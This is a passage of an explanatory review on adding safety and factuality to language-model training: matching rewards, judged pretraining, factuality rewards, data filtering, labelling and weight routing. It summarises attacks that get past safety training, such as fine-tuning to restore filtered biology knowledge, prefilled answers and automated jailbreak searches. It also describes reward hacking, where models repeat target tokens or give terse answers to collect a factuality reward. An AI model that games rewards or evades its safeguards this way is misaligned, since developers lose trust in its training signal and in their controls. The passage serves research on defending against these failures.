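Tian and colleagues wanted to make such training cheaper. They apply reinforcement learning to a small set of selected tokens and the ordinary next-token loss to all the rest. For a selected token, the reward is

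$$r = (1 - w)\, r_{\text{match}} + w\, r_{\text{len}}$$

where $r_{\text{match}}$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and $w$ sets the weight of a bonus for reasoning at the right length. The bonus peaks when the chain of thought uses exactly its budget of tokens. The budget starts at 800 and shrinks to 160 by the end of training, while the selection shifts from easier tokens to harder ones.

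The abstract reports an improvement of up to 64.91% over Reinforcement Pre-Training in next-token accuracy. That figure compares models with different starting points, so the breakdown is more informative:

| Training | Starting model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct prediction | Qwen3-14B | 35.84 |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | as reported by Tian and colleagues | 35.85 |
| Reinforcement Mid-Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.87 |
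| Reinforcement Mid-Training without next-token loss | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 33.84 |
| Reinforcement Mid-Training | Qwen3-14B | 59.12 |

With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model that Dong and colleagues used, the relative improvement is about 31%. The improvement disappears without the next-token loss. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same documents with next-token loss alone, so it isn't clear how much the matching reward contributed to accuracy. The trained models reasoned for fewer than 190 tokens on average, compared with 872 for Reinforcement Pre-Training, and this reduction is easier to attribute to the new design.

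### An answer key in every document

The best argument for matching rewards is that the document supplies them. Human preferences are expensive to collect, and questions with checkable answers are scarce, but a program can check a prediction of the next word in any document. Dong and colleagues argue that this turns the whole pretraining corpus into material for reinforcement learning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues have some evidence that the text needn't be mathematical. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on academic papers, mathematics textbooks or questions and answers from web pages, its average score rose from 34.2 to about 42 in each case.

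A fixed rule is also hard to cheat. A policy model might learn to write in a style that a judge overrates, but a byte comparison will mark 15:50 as different from 15:45 whatever the style. This advantage is weaker for the other rewards. Li and colleagues rely on a language model to compare meanings, though comparing two sentences is easier than deciding whether one of them is true. Dong and colleagues warn that rewarding thoughts for their helpfulness, as RLP does, invites a shortcut. They say the model in Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method of this kind, tended to repeat the target token in its reasoning.

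Rewarding agreement with the original text also helps with factuality, because a document can contain facts that no existing model has learned. A judge may mark such a fact as made up, but a reward for matching the text still teaches it.

### An unsafe passage and a false one

Rewarding agreement with the original text is a problem when that text is harmful. In the forum thread about the barking dog, the original reply urges the man to hurt the animal. Li and colleagues' method gives a model the full reward for predicting this reply, even in different words. It gives no reward for advice to keep a log of the noise and go to the council, because that doesn't mean the same as the original. A safety judge would reverse these scores. Li and colleagues filter their web text before training, which may remove some threads like this, but the reward itself doesn't depend on whether the prediction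 is harmful.

Suppose a health page reads "If your cold won't go away, ask your doctor for" and continues "antibiotics, which kill the virus." Antibiotics don't kill viruses, but Dong and colleagues' reward for "antibiotics" is still 1. Under RLP, the thought "this page seems unreliable, so it will probably recommend antibiotics" earns a positive reward if it makes the word more likely. The thought "antibiotics don't work on viruses, so the page won't recommend them" is medically sound but probably earns a negative reward.

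Tan and colleagues' factuality judge checks a continuation against both general knowledge and the original suffix. On the health page the two conflict, and a judge with medical knowledge may well be right about antibiotics and prefer a continuation that recommends rest. But if a local history page gives the wrong year for the opening of a village school, the judge probably has only the page to check against, so its factuality score becomes much like a matching reward.

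The form of the matching reward also affects how often the model repeats an error. Suppose 60% of otherwise indistinguishable pages make the claim about antibiotics and 40% deny it. Ordinary pretraining leads a model to make the claim 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, this model's average reward is 0.52 ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$), while a model that always makes the claim averages 0.6. Perfect training on this reward would therefore make the model always repeat the claim, raising its error rate from 60% to 100% if the claim is false and lowering it from 40% to zero if the claim is true.

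Accurate documents can also cause problems when they include facts a model has no way of knowing, such as some birthdays. Under the 0-or-1 reward, naming a random day earns the reward about once in 365 tries, while admitting ignorance earns nothing unless the biographer did the same. Dong and colleagues also select the positions where a small model is most uncertain, which could easily include facts like these. RLP discourages such guesses. If a thought puts 90% of the probability on one arbitrary day, its reward is about 5.8 in the rare case that the day is right and about -2.3 otherwise, so its average reward is well below zero.

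A defender of matching rewards could reply that predicting a claim is different from endorsing it. To predict what an unreliable page will say next, a model may have to recognise that the page is unreliable, which is useful knowledge. Post-training can then teach the model to answer in its own voice without repeating the errors. This reply is reasonable, especially for methods in which the model writes out its reasoning, but the matching reward still leaves safety and factuality to another stage. A developer could also use both rewards, matching on reliable documents and judging on the rest, but would first have to separate the two groups, probably with another model because there are so many documents.

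The main results of the four papers cover next-token accuracy, mathematics, science, reasoning and general knowledge, but include no safety benchmark or test of hallucination. RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score from 50.1 to 56.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A multiple-choice score is some evidence of what a model knows, but it doesn't show how often the model invents facts when it writes freely.

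The closest measurement comes from a control run in which Tan and colleagues continued ordinary next-token training on text selected for its unsafe content. The model's average safety score fell only from 76.9 to 75.5. Its original pretraining presumably included plenty of similar text, so the small drop is weak evidence about a model trained this way from the start. The control run also did not include reasoning, and nobody has yet reported whether a model that uses reasoning to predict abusive text accurately becomes more likely to write it.

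## The case for leaving safety and factuality to post-training

Matching rewards leave safety and factuality to a later stage of training, and there is a good case that both belong there. On this view, pretraining should teach a model as much as possible about what people write, including what is cruel or mistaken, and post-training should determine how the model behaves. A developer who waits can first find out what the finished base model knows, and can change the rules without repeating pretraining.

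### The cost of changing a rule

Suppose a developer lets its model discuss doses of common medicines and later decides to forbid this. If the model learned its rules in post-training, the developer can change the training examples and repeat post-training from the saved base model. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent training Olmo 3. If the model instead learned the rule from a judge during pretraining, the developer has to repeat pretraining, the longest stage, or use post-training anyway to change the finished model's behavior.

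Late revisions are also becoming easier to automate. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that find a model's errors, look up possible remedies, prepare data and retrain the model. In 24 hours, on the equivalent of eight H20 processors, it raised scores on 11 tasks by an average of 18.29 percentage points for base models and 11.97 for models that could already follow instructions. These were gains in skill, and a rule about medicines might be harder to teach, but the system used a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a pretraining run.

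The argument is weaker for rules that rarely change. Advice on medicines may change, but no developer is likely to decide next year that its model should encourage cruelty to dogs. A developer could teach the settled rules in pretraining and the rest in post-training. That would require a more specific judge than the one Tan and colleagues use. Their safety prompt doesn't define "safe", so the new model learns every rule the judge happens to apply, settled or not.

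### Recognising harmful text

A model that has read a lot of abuse may be easier to stop from writing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, base this idea on how networks store concepts. Roughly speaking, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. A network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. The overlap of concept $i$ is

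$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If a model's direction for abuse nearly coincides with its direction for football, say, then suppressing abuse will also spoil what the model writes about football. In a toy network with twelve features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others. As it became more common, its overlap fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

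Li, Chen and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share ranged from 0 to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained each mixture twice. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the 25% model than in the clean one.

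The differences were larger when they tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the activations of 30 of the model's components along the toxicity direction as the model generates text. An automatic rater scored the output on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP), from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean model | RTP, 10% 4chan |
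|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The gap was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity scores but damaged the model's general ability. On ordinary web text, the model assigned the average token about half the probability it had before. Weak steering did almost no such damage. Adding more 4chan text stopped helping once it made up between 10 and 15% of the training data.

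The researchers also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other, though part of that difference could be due to chance.

These models were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion for Olmo 3. Even after filtering, a corpus as large as Olmo 3's may contain enough abusive text for a model to learn the concept well, in which case adding more would help less.

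The study is evidence against deleting harmful text, but Tan and colleagues keep it in the prefixes. It is an open question whether a model forms an equally clear concept of abuse from prefixes alone, because every model in the experiment learned from the forum by ordinary next-token prediction.

### One base model and many products

A company could post-train one copy of a base model as a tutor for children and another as a writing tool for novelists. Rewarding safe continuations during pretraining would make the second product worse if it left the model unable to write convincing villains, a risk that Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

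Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading chat models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character profile and a scene, with the instruction to perform as an expert actor. Language models then listed the places where the performance was out of character and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

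where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the highest of them, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks, which makes up for the extra chances of error in a longer performance. Moral paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop therefore comes with selfishness, before the characters turn malicious.

In one scene, a manipulative fairy queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, the model with the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, had the two shout insults and threats at each other. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceit more than it discourages plain aggression.

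That explanation is a guess, because they didn't test base models or compare any model with and without safety training. Villains might be harder to write, or models may have seen fewer of them, since villains make up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the collection the test characters come from. The results for individual traits don't fully fit the explanation either. Villains described as loyal drew larger penalties than villains described as cruel (3.74 against 3.33), although safety training would hardly discourage loyalty. There were only 23 loyal villains, so this is a hint at most.

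If safety training is to blame, the study is awkward for supporters of leaving safety to post-training, since developers do most safety training at that stage. Supporters can answer that only the post-trained copy is damaged, and that the company can still make its tool for novelists from the base model. Judged pretraining leaves no such neutral copy, unless the control tokens that Tan and colleagues suggest work well enough to replace it.

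### Rewards for questions

Factuality is hard to define for continuations of arbitrary web text, because the text might be a ghost story, a parody or an advertisement with a price that was right in 2009. Post-training avoids much of this difficulty because the developer can choose questions whose answers someone can look up.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that early preference training improved truthfulness on several evaluations. But human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that training on their preferences can therefore reward fabrication. Newer methods check answers against documents.

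Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, begin with real user requests that call for checkable facts. For each request they collect up to ten web pages in advance, and they drop requests with fewer than three. During training, the policy model writes an answer, a search picks out the eight most relevant chunks of those pages, and another language model looks for contradictions. The reward for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

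$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved text} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A long biography with one wrong date gets no reward, while "I don't know" gets the full reward. GRPO trains the model on this reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When that penalty was too weak, the model got the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers.

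The results below are for Qwen3-8B, an open model that had already been post-trained. AlpacaEval is the instruction-following test that Lanchantin and colleagues also used.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on more and less factual answers | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
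| Reward for general quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Reward for no contradictions | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

In biographies, the model trained on the last reward made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was right about as often as before, so it had kept its knowledge and mostly stopped guessing.

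During training, the reward doesn't penalize an invented detail that none of the pages mentions, because the detail doesn't contradict them. The test of long answers was stricter, counting a claim as an error unless a page supported it, and it still showed the improvement.

The reward for general quality made long answers less factual. Tan and colleagues' quality-only run carries a similar risk, because its judge considers accuracy only if both continuations are coherent.

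Post-training may cause some of the factual errors that its defenders expect it to fix. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train models that write out their reasoning before they answer, a type of model that can be less factual. On six sets of long-answer questions, a web search supported 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglects factuality.

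Their reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

where $T$ is the number of factual claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. It is there because an answer can be accurate and useless. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited a long list of true facts about immigration law.

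| Reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The model with the most accurate and detailed answers scored lowest with the judge, GPT-4o. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose a version without the bonus for detail ($\lambda = 0$) as their main model. They used about 7,000 prompts, including those for a first round of supervised fine-tuning. No person checked the results, and training and testing relied on versions of the same claim-checking procedure, so the model may have learned some of that procedure's quirks.

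*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses both methods for comparison, as its two representative examples of reinforcement learning for factual long answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) extends the checking to the reasoning, comparing each sentence of it with evidence. None of these rewards would transfer easily to a forum thread about a barking dog, which makes few claims that a search could check.

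### Guessing in pretraining and in tests

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason why base models need correcting. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training text and half random, plausible falsehoods. Use the language model to sort them, calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible falsehoods and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of valid statements. Then

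$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the mixture that it sorts wrongly. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will therefore produce false ones. Suppose the statements are all birthdays that the model could not have learned. It sorts them no better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.003. Unless $\delta$ is large, nearly every birthday the model produces will be wrong.

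The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Next-token training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

For facts that follow no pattern, the bound is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* adds that there is no statistical reason for such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, such as the titles of books and articles.

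The bound is informative only for models that stay calibrated. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it would predict text very badly and have a large $\delta$. This supports using pretraining for prediction and another process to remove the resulting errors, but it doesn't show that the other process has to come later. Tan and colleagues' model learns from judged continuations, so it need not stay calibrated to the original text, and a judge could in principle push its error rate below the bound for calibrated models.

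Post-trained models still hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare them. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for "I don't know" but may still score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

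"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point from answering and does better to abstain.

If they are right, hallucination persists because post-training has rewarded the wrong thing, and its persistence isn't evidence that post-training comes too late. Consistent with this account, when Chen, Asai and colleagues gave full credit for "I don't know" during post-training, wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The account also suggests that pretraining alone may not solve the problem. A model that learned caution from a judge during pretraining would still go through post-training, where it could learn to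 guess again if its developer wanted high scores on the usual tests.

Another reason to wait until post-training to teach caution is that a model's knowledge keeps changing during pretraining. Suppose a judge penalises wrong guesses about a physicist's birthday in the first week, and the model learns to leave the date out. A month later, it has read the date several times and ought to state it. Once pretraining is over, a developer can test what the model knows and reward it for claiming no more than that. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar by basing its reward on verified facts that the base model can already express.

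Because they started late, Chen, Asai and colleagues also had a model that could already output "I don't know", so training only had to make that response more frequent. A base model halfway through a biography almost never generates an admission of ignorance, so the judge would rarely have one to reward. A rewriter could add one, but it would read oddly in the middle of a biography, and the quality judge might well score it lower.

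## The case for changing the pretraining text instead

Next-token prediction teaches a model to write the kind of text it is trained on, so a developer who wants different behaviour from pretraining can change the text. A classifier or a rewriting model processes the corpus once, before training starts, and the new model then trains on the result with the ordinary loss. Self-Improving Pretraining takes far more compute because it needs fresh rollouts and judgments throughout training. If changing the text made models equally safe, there would be little reason to use the extra compute.

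Some developers already change the pretraining text and rely on post-training for the rest of the safety work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes not-safe-for-work content and sensitive personal data from the corpus. After pretraining, the developers train a separate copy of the model for safety and distil its behaviour into the final model.

### Deleting documents

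The best evidence for deletion concerns dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but less dangerous topics, such as the genetics of viruses.

Their filter has two stages. A program searches each document for terms such as "pathogen", which a language model extracted from 24,453 texts on these topics. It flags documents that contain at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining corpus. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. For most of the corpus, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the program flagged. One version used the classifier for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, where it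 cut deletions from 9.4% of documents to 5%. They estimate that filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. When the prompt included all the answers, they did somewhat better, but still worse than a model trained on the full corpus. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to drop overall.

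The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. One of the post-training methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid this protection but had no effect on the filtered models. This makes sense if post-training hides knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

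O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much for an attacker who already has the computers and the code. They expect the text to be harder to get, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. Filtering also gives no protection when the attacker supplies the information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

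Deleting a whole document wastes harmless text when only a sentence or two is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

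The largest model trained with the placeholder, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew. The filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams and did not get noticeably worse at the subjects the researchers wanted to keep.

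Rewarding safe continuations is a weaker way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model than deleting the text that contains it. The reward can make the model less likely to write out a dangerous laboratory protocol, but in continued pretraining the model may have already read the protocol. Deletion is less obviously suited to preventing cruelty, because a model can learn cruelty from millions of ordinary arguments and needs no special knowledge to express it.

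### Labelling text as good or bad

A developer can mark bad text instead of deleting it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of using a score for each sentence or line during pretraining. An automatic scorer supplied the score $R$ for each of three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding the disclosure of personal information, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. The methods differ mainly in what they do with low-scoring text.

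| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average score |
| Conditional training | Keeps the text and puts a "bad" marker before each low-scoring segment |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of each of its tokens |
| Reward-weighted regression | Keeps the text but multiplies its training signal by $\exp(R/\beta)$, which is smaller for low scores |
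| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, using the score minus the model's own estimate of it |

Conditional training came out best overall. For a document with segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, it maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where each $c^i$ is a "good" marker if the segment's score reaches a threshold and a "bad" marker otherwise. This is next-token prediction on text with extra tokens in it. To use the finished model, the developer supplies the "good" marker and lets the model continue.

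Suppose a forum has 100 replies, of which 30 are insults, and a scorer catches 27 of the insults without flagging anything else. A model that fits the unlabelled replies perfectly writes an insult 30% of the time. If the replies are labelled, the "good" marker precedes the 73 unflagged replies, 3 of which are insults, so a model trained on them writes an insult about 4% of the time after that marker. Filtering out the flagged replies also gives 4%, because the same 73 replies remain. But a model trained on the filtered text learns nothing from the other 27, which may contain useful vocabulary, grammar and facts.

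The experiments fit this account fairly well. On offensive text, conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was usually close behind, but for personal information and Python style it reduced general ability more than any other method. General ability was measured by how far the model's output diverged from that of a much stronger model. The two regression methods barely reduced unwanted text, and unlikelihood training worked well only against offensive text. Conditional training did worse than filtering on a test of writing working code.

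Korbak and colleagues also tested introducing the labels late, after ordinary models had completed half or nine tenths of pretraining. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, the one with labels for the second half scored 0.0018, and the one with labels for the last tenth scored 0.0023. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information, it needed ten rounds to make the model with labels throughout score as badly as a late-labelled model did after one.

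This was early support for acting during pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The model with labels throughout was trained on twice as many labelled tokens as one comparison model and about ten times as many as the other, and Korbak and colleagues link alignment to the quantity of feedback. They also tried reinforcement learning as a late method but left it out because its results weren't competitive, so the study is weak evidence about a good modern post-training pipeline. The models had only 124 million parameters, and the scorers that labelled the training text also graded the results.

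### Rewriting and tagging

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combine several changes to the text. Two classifiers give each document a score from 0 for the safest to 5 for the most harmful, and the pipeline uses the higher of the two. What happens next depends on the score:

- Text with a score of 0 stays as it is.
- For scores from 1 to 3, a language model rewrites the text to explain the risks or the history behind it.
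- Text with a score of 4 or 5 becomes the basis for dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and gives a reason. Another step turns these dialogues into articles about the ethical issue.

In one example, the original is a page from an online picture gallery showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with a short factual caption and an empty comment section. The rewrite is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and why they were wrong. It keeps the historical subject but leaves out the town and the year, at least at the start.

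Maini and colleagues also insert a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, with the tags making up 5% of the input's length. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful text. During generation, a search procedure can keep several drafts and, at each step, discard the half most likely to produce the tag next.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all similar safety training, after which the models almost never complied with harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tested them again.

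| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewrites | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8 |

Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%. The changes also helped before any post-training, when the standard model completed 44% of unsafe prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%.

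These differences are large, but they don't hold for every attack. O'Brien and colleagues retested the models and found that the filtered variants were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. Prompts containing a series of examples also got past the models' safety training.

Tan and colleagues, by contrast, rewrite only the suffix and leave the hostile prefix in place. They use plain training on such rewrites as a baseline for their method. In their survey of earlier work, they credit a combination of rewriting and special tokens to "Min et al. (2023)", but they use the same citation for FActScore, a test of factuality. They probably meant *Safety Pretraining*, which fits the description.

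### Unsafe answers from safe text

A model trained on a corpus with no unsafe statements can still give unsafe answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. "Drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe, because a patient may need to know about side effects. The reverse, "heart failure can be caused by drug B", counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. Both statements express the same fact, so a model trained only on the first may infer the second.

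The researchers trained small models on this world, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and attacked them in two ways. In one attack, they wrote the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. In the other, they first fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Success when the attacker starts the answer (%) | Success after harmless fine-tuning (%) |
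|---|---|---|
| Delete the harmful statements | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Delete them and add safety verdicts | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Accuracy on those questions was 75% with safety verdicts.

For real text, Li, Tang and colleagues propose inserting verdicts. A small classifier reads each passage of up to about 100 words, and the pipeline adds "Safe" or "Unsafe" after it. If the passage is unsafe, the pipeline also adds the category of harm and ends the document there. The model therefore learns to check what it has just written and to stop if the check fails. Korbak and colleagues put their marker before the text, so it works as an instruction rather than a check.

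On 100 billion tokens of web text, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with verdicts resisted attacks through its input better than a standard model. It also beat Maini and colleagues' model, but the two models differed in training data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The verdicts were also in the post-training data, so the benefit doesn't come from pretraining alone.

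An invented world with such tidy reversals may exaggerate the problem, but *No Safe Dose* (2026) found something similar in image generators. Models trained only on images that a filter had passed as safe still produced some unsafe ones. The paper argues that unsafe images that the filter missed can't fully explain this. Further training on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs.

The same difficulty is even clearer with factuality. A model can invent a birthday when every birthday in its corpus is correct, so there is no false document to delete, label or rewrite. Changing the text could remove common misconceptions, but the main experiments on this approach concern harmful content and dangerous knowledge, not hallucination.

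### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters also make mistakes, and a model may learn a lot from the dangerous documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the text and controls where in the network the model stores what it learns. The method reserves a small part of each layer for one subject, trains the model, and then sets the reserved weights to zero.

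In their main experiment, they train a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject. In each layer, the reserved part is one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units. Training treats an article differently depending on its label.

| Article | While the model predicts the text | When training adjusts the weights |
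|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights take part | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as another subject | The reserved weights are zero | Only the general weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights can change |

The second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so that they can later be removed. The third row explains why the method can tolerate missed documents. Once labelled biology has trained the reserved weights, they already predict biology well, so an unlabelled biology article mostly adjusts those same weights.

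Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the general weights. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest one tested had only 64 million parameters.

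For biology, they compared the method with two filters. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than the 325 after weak filtering. It took only 50 steps when a standard method had been used to remove the knowledge after training.

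One training run yields two models, since the developer can keep a copy with the reserved weights for trusted users such as medical researchers. This partly answers the objection that intervening in pretraining leaves no neutral base model for other products. But Shilov and colleagues tested only the removal of a language and a school subject, and they measured removal by how badly the model predicts text. They didn't test a tendency such as cruelty, which may not have as clear a boundary as a language does.

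### Responding to an unsafe opening

Tan and colleagues object that a model trained on filtered text can't handle unsafe input. Maini and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they removed all but the safest documents and the success rate of harmful requests rose by five percentage points. They think the model had too little exposure to unsafe patterns. The models trained on 4chan posts also support the objection, since they became less toxic than models trained on clean text after both received the same treatment. But the safest documents are also a smaller and narrower corpus, which may explain some of the five-point increase. Maini and colleagues warn that training on them alone risks losing factual coverage.

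Korbak and colleagues, however, found evidence in favor of filtering. They had a language model search for prompts that would provoke offensive or otherwise unwanted text. After ten rounds, filtering and conditional training were the most robust methods overall, and both beat ordinary pretraining on offensive text. The filtered models hadn't received any safety training after pretraining. Filtering may therefore make a model less likely to produce unwanted text before safety training, but also make it harder to train to refuse later.

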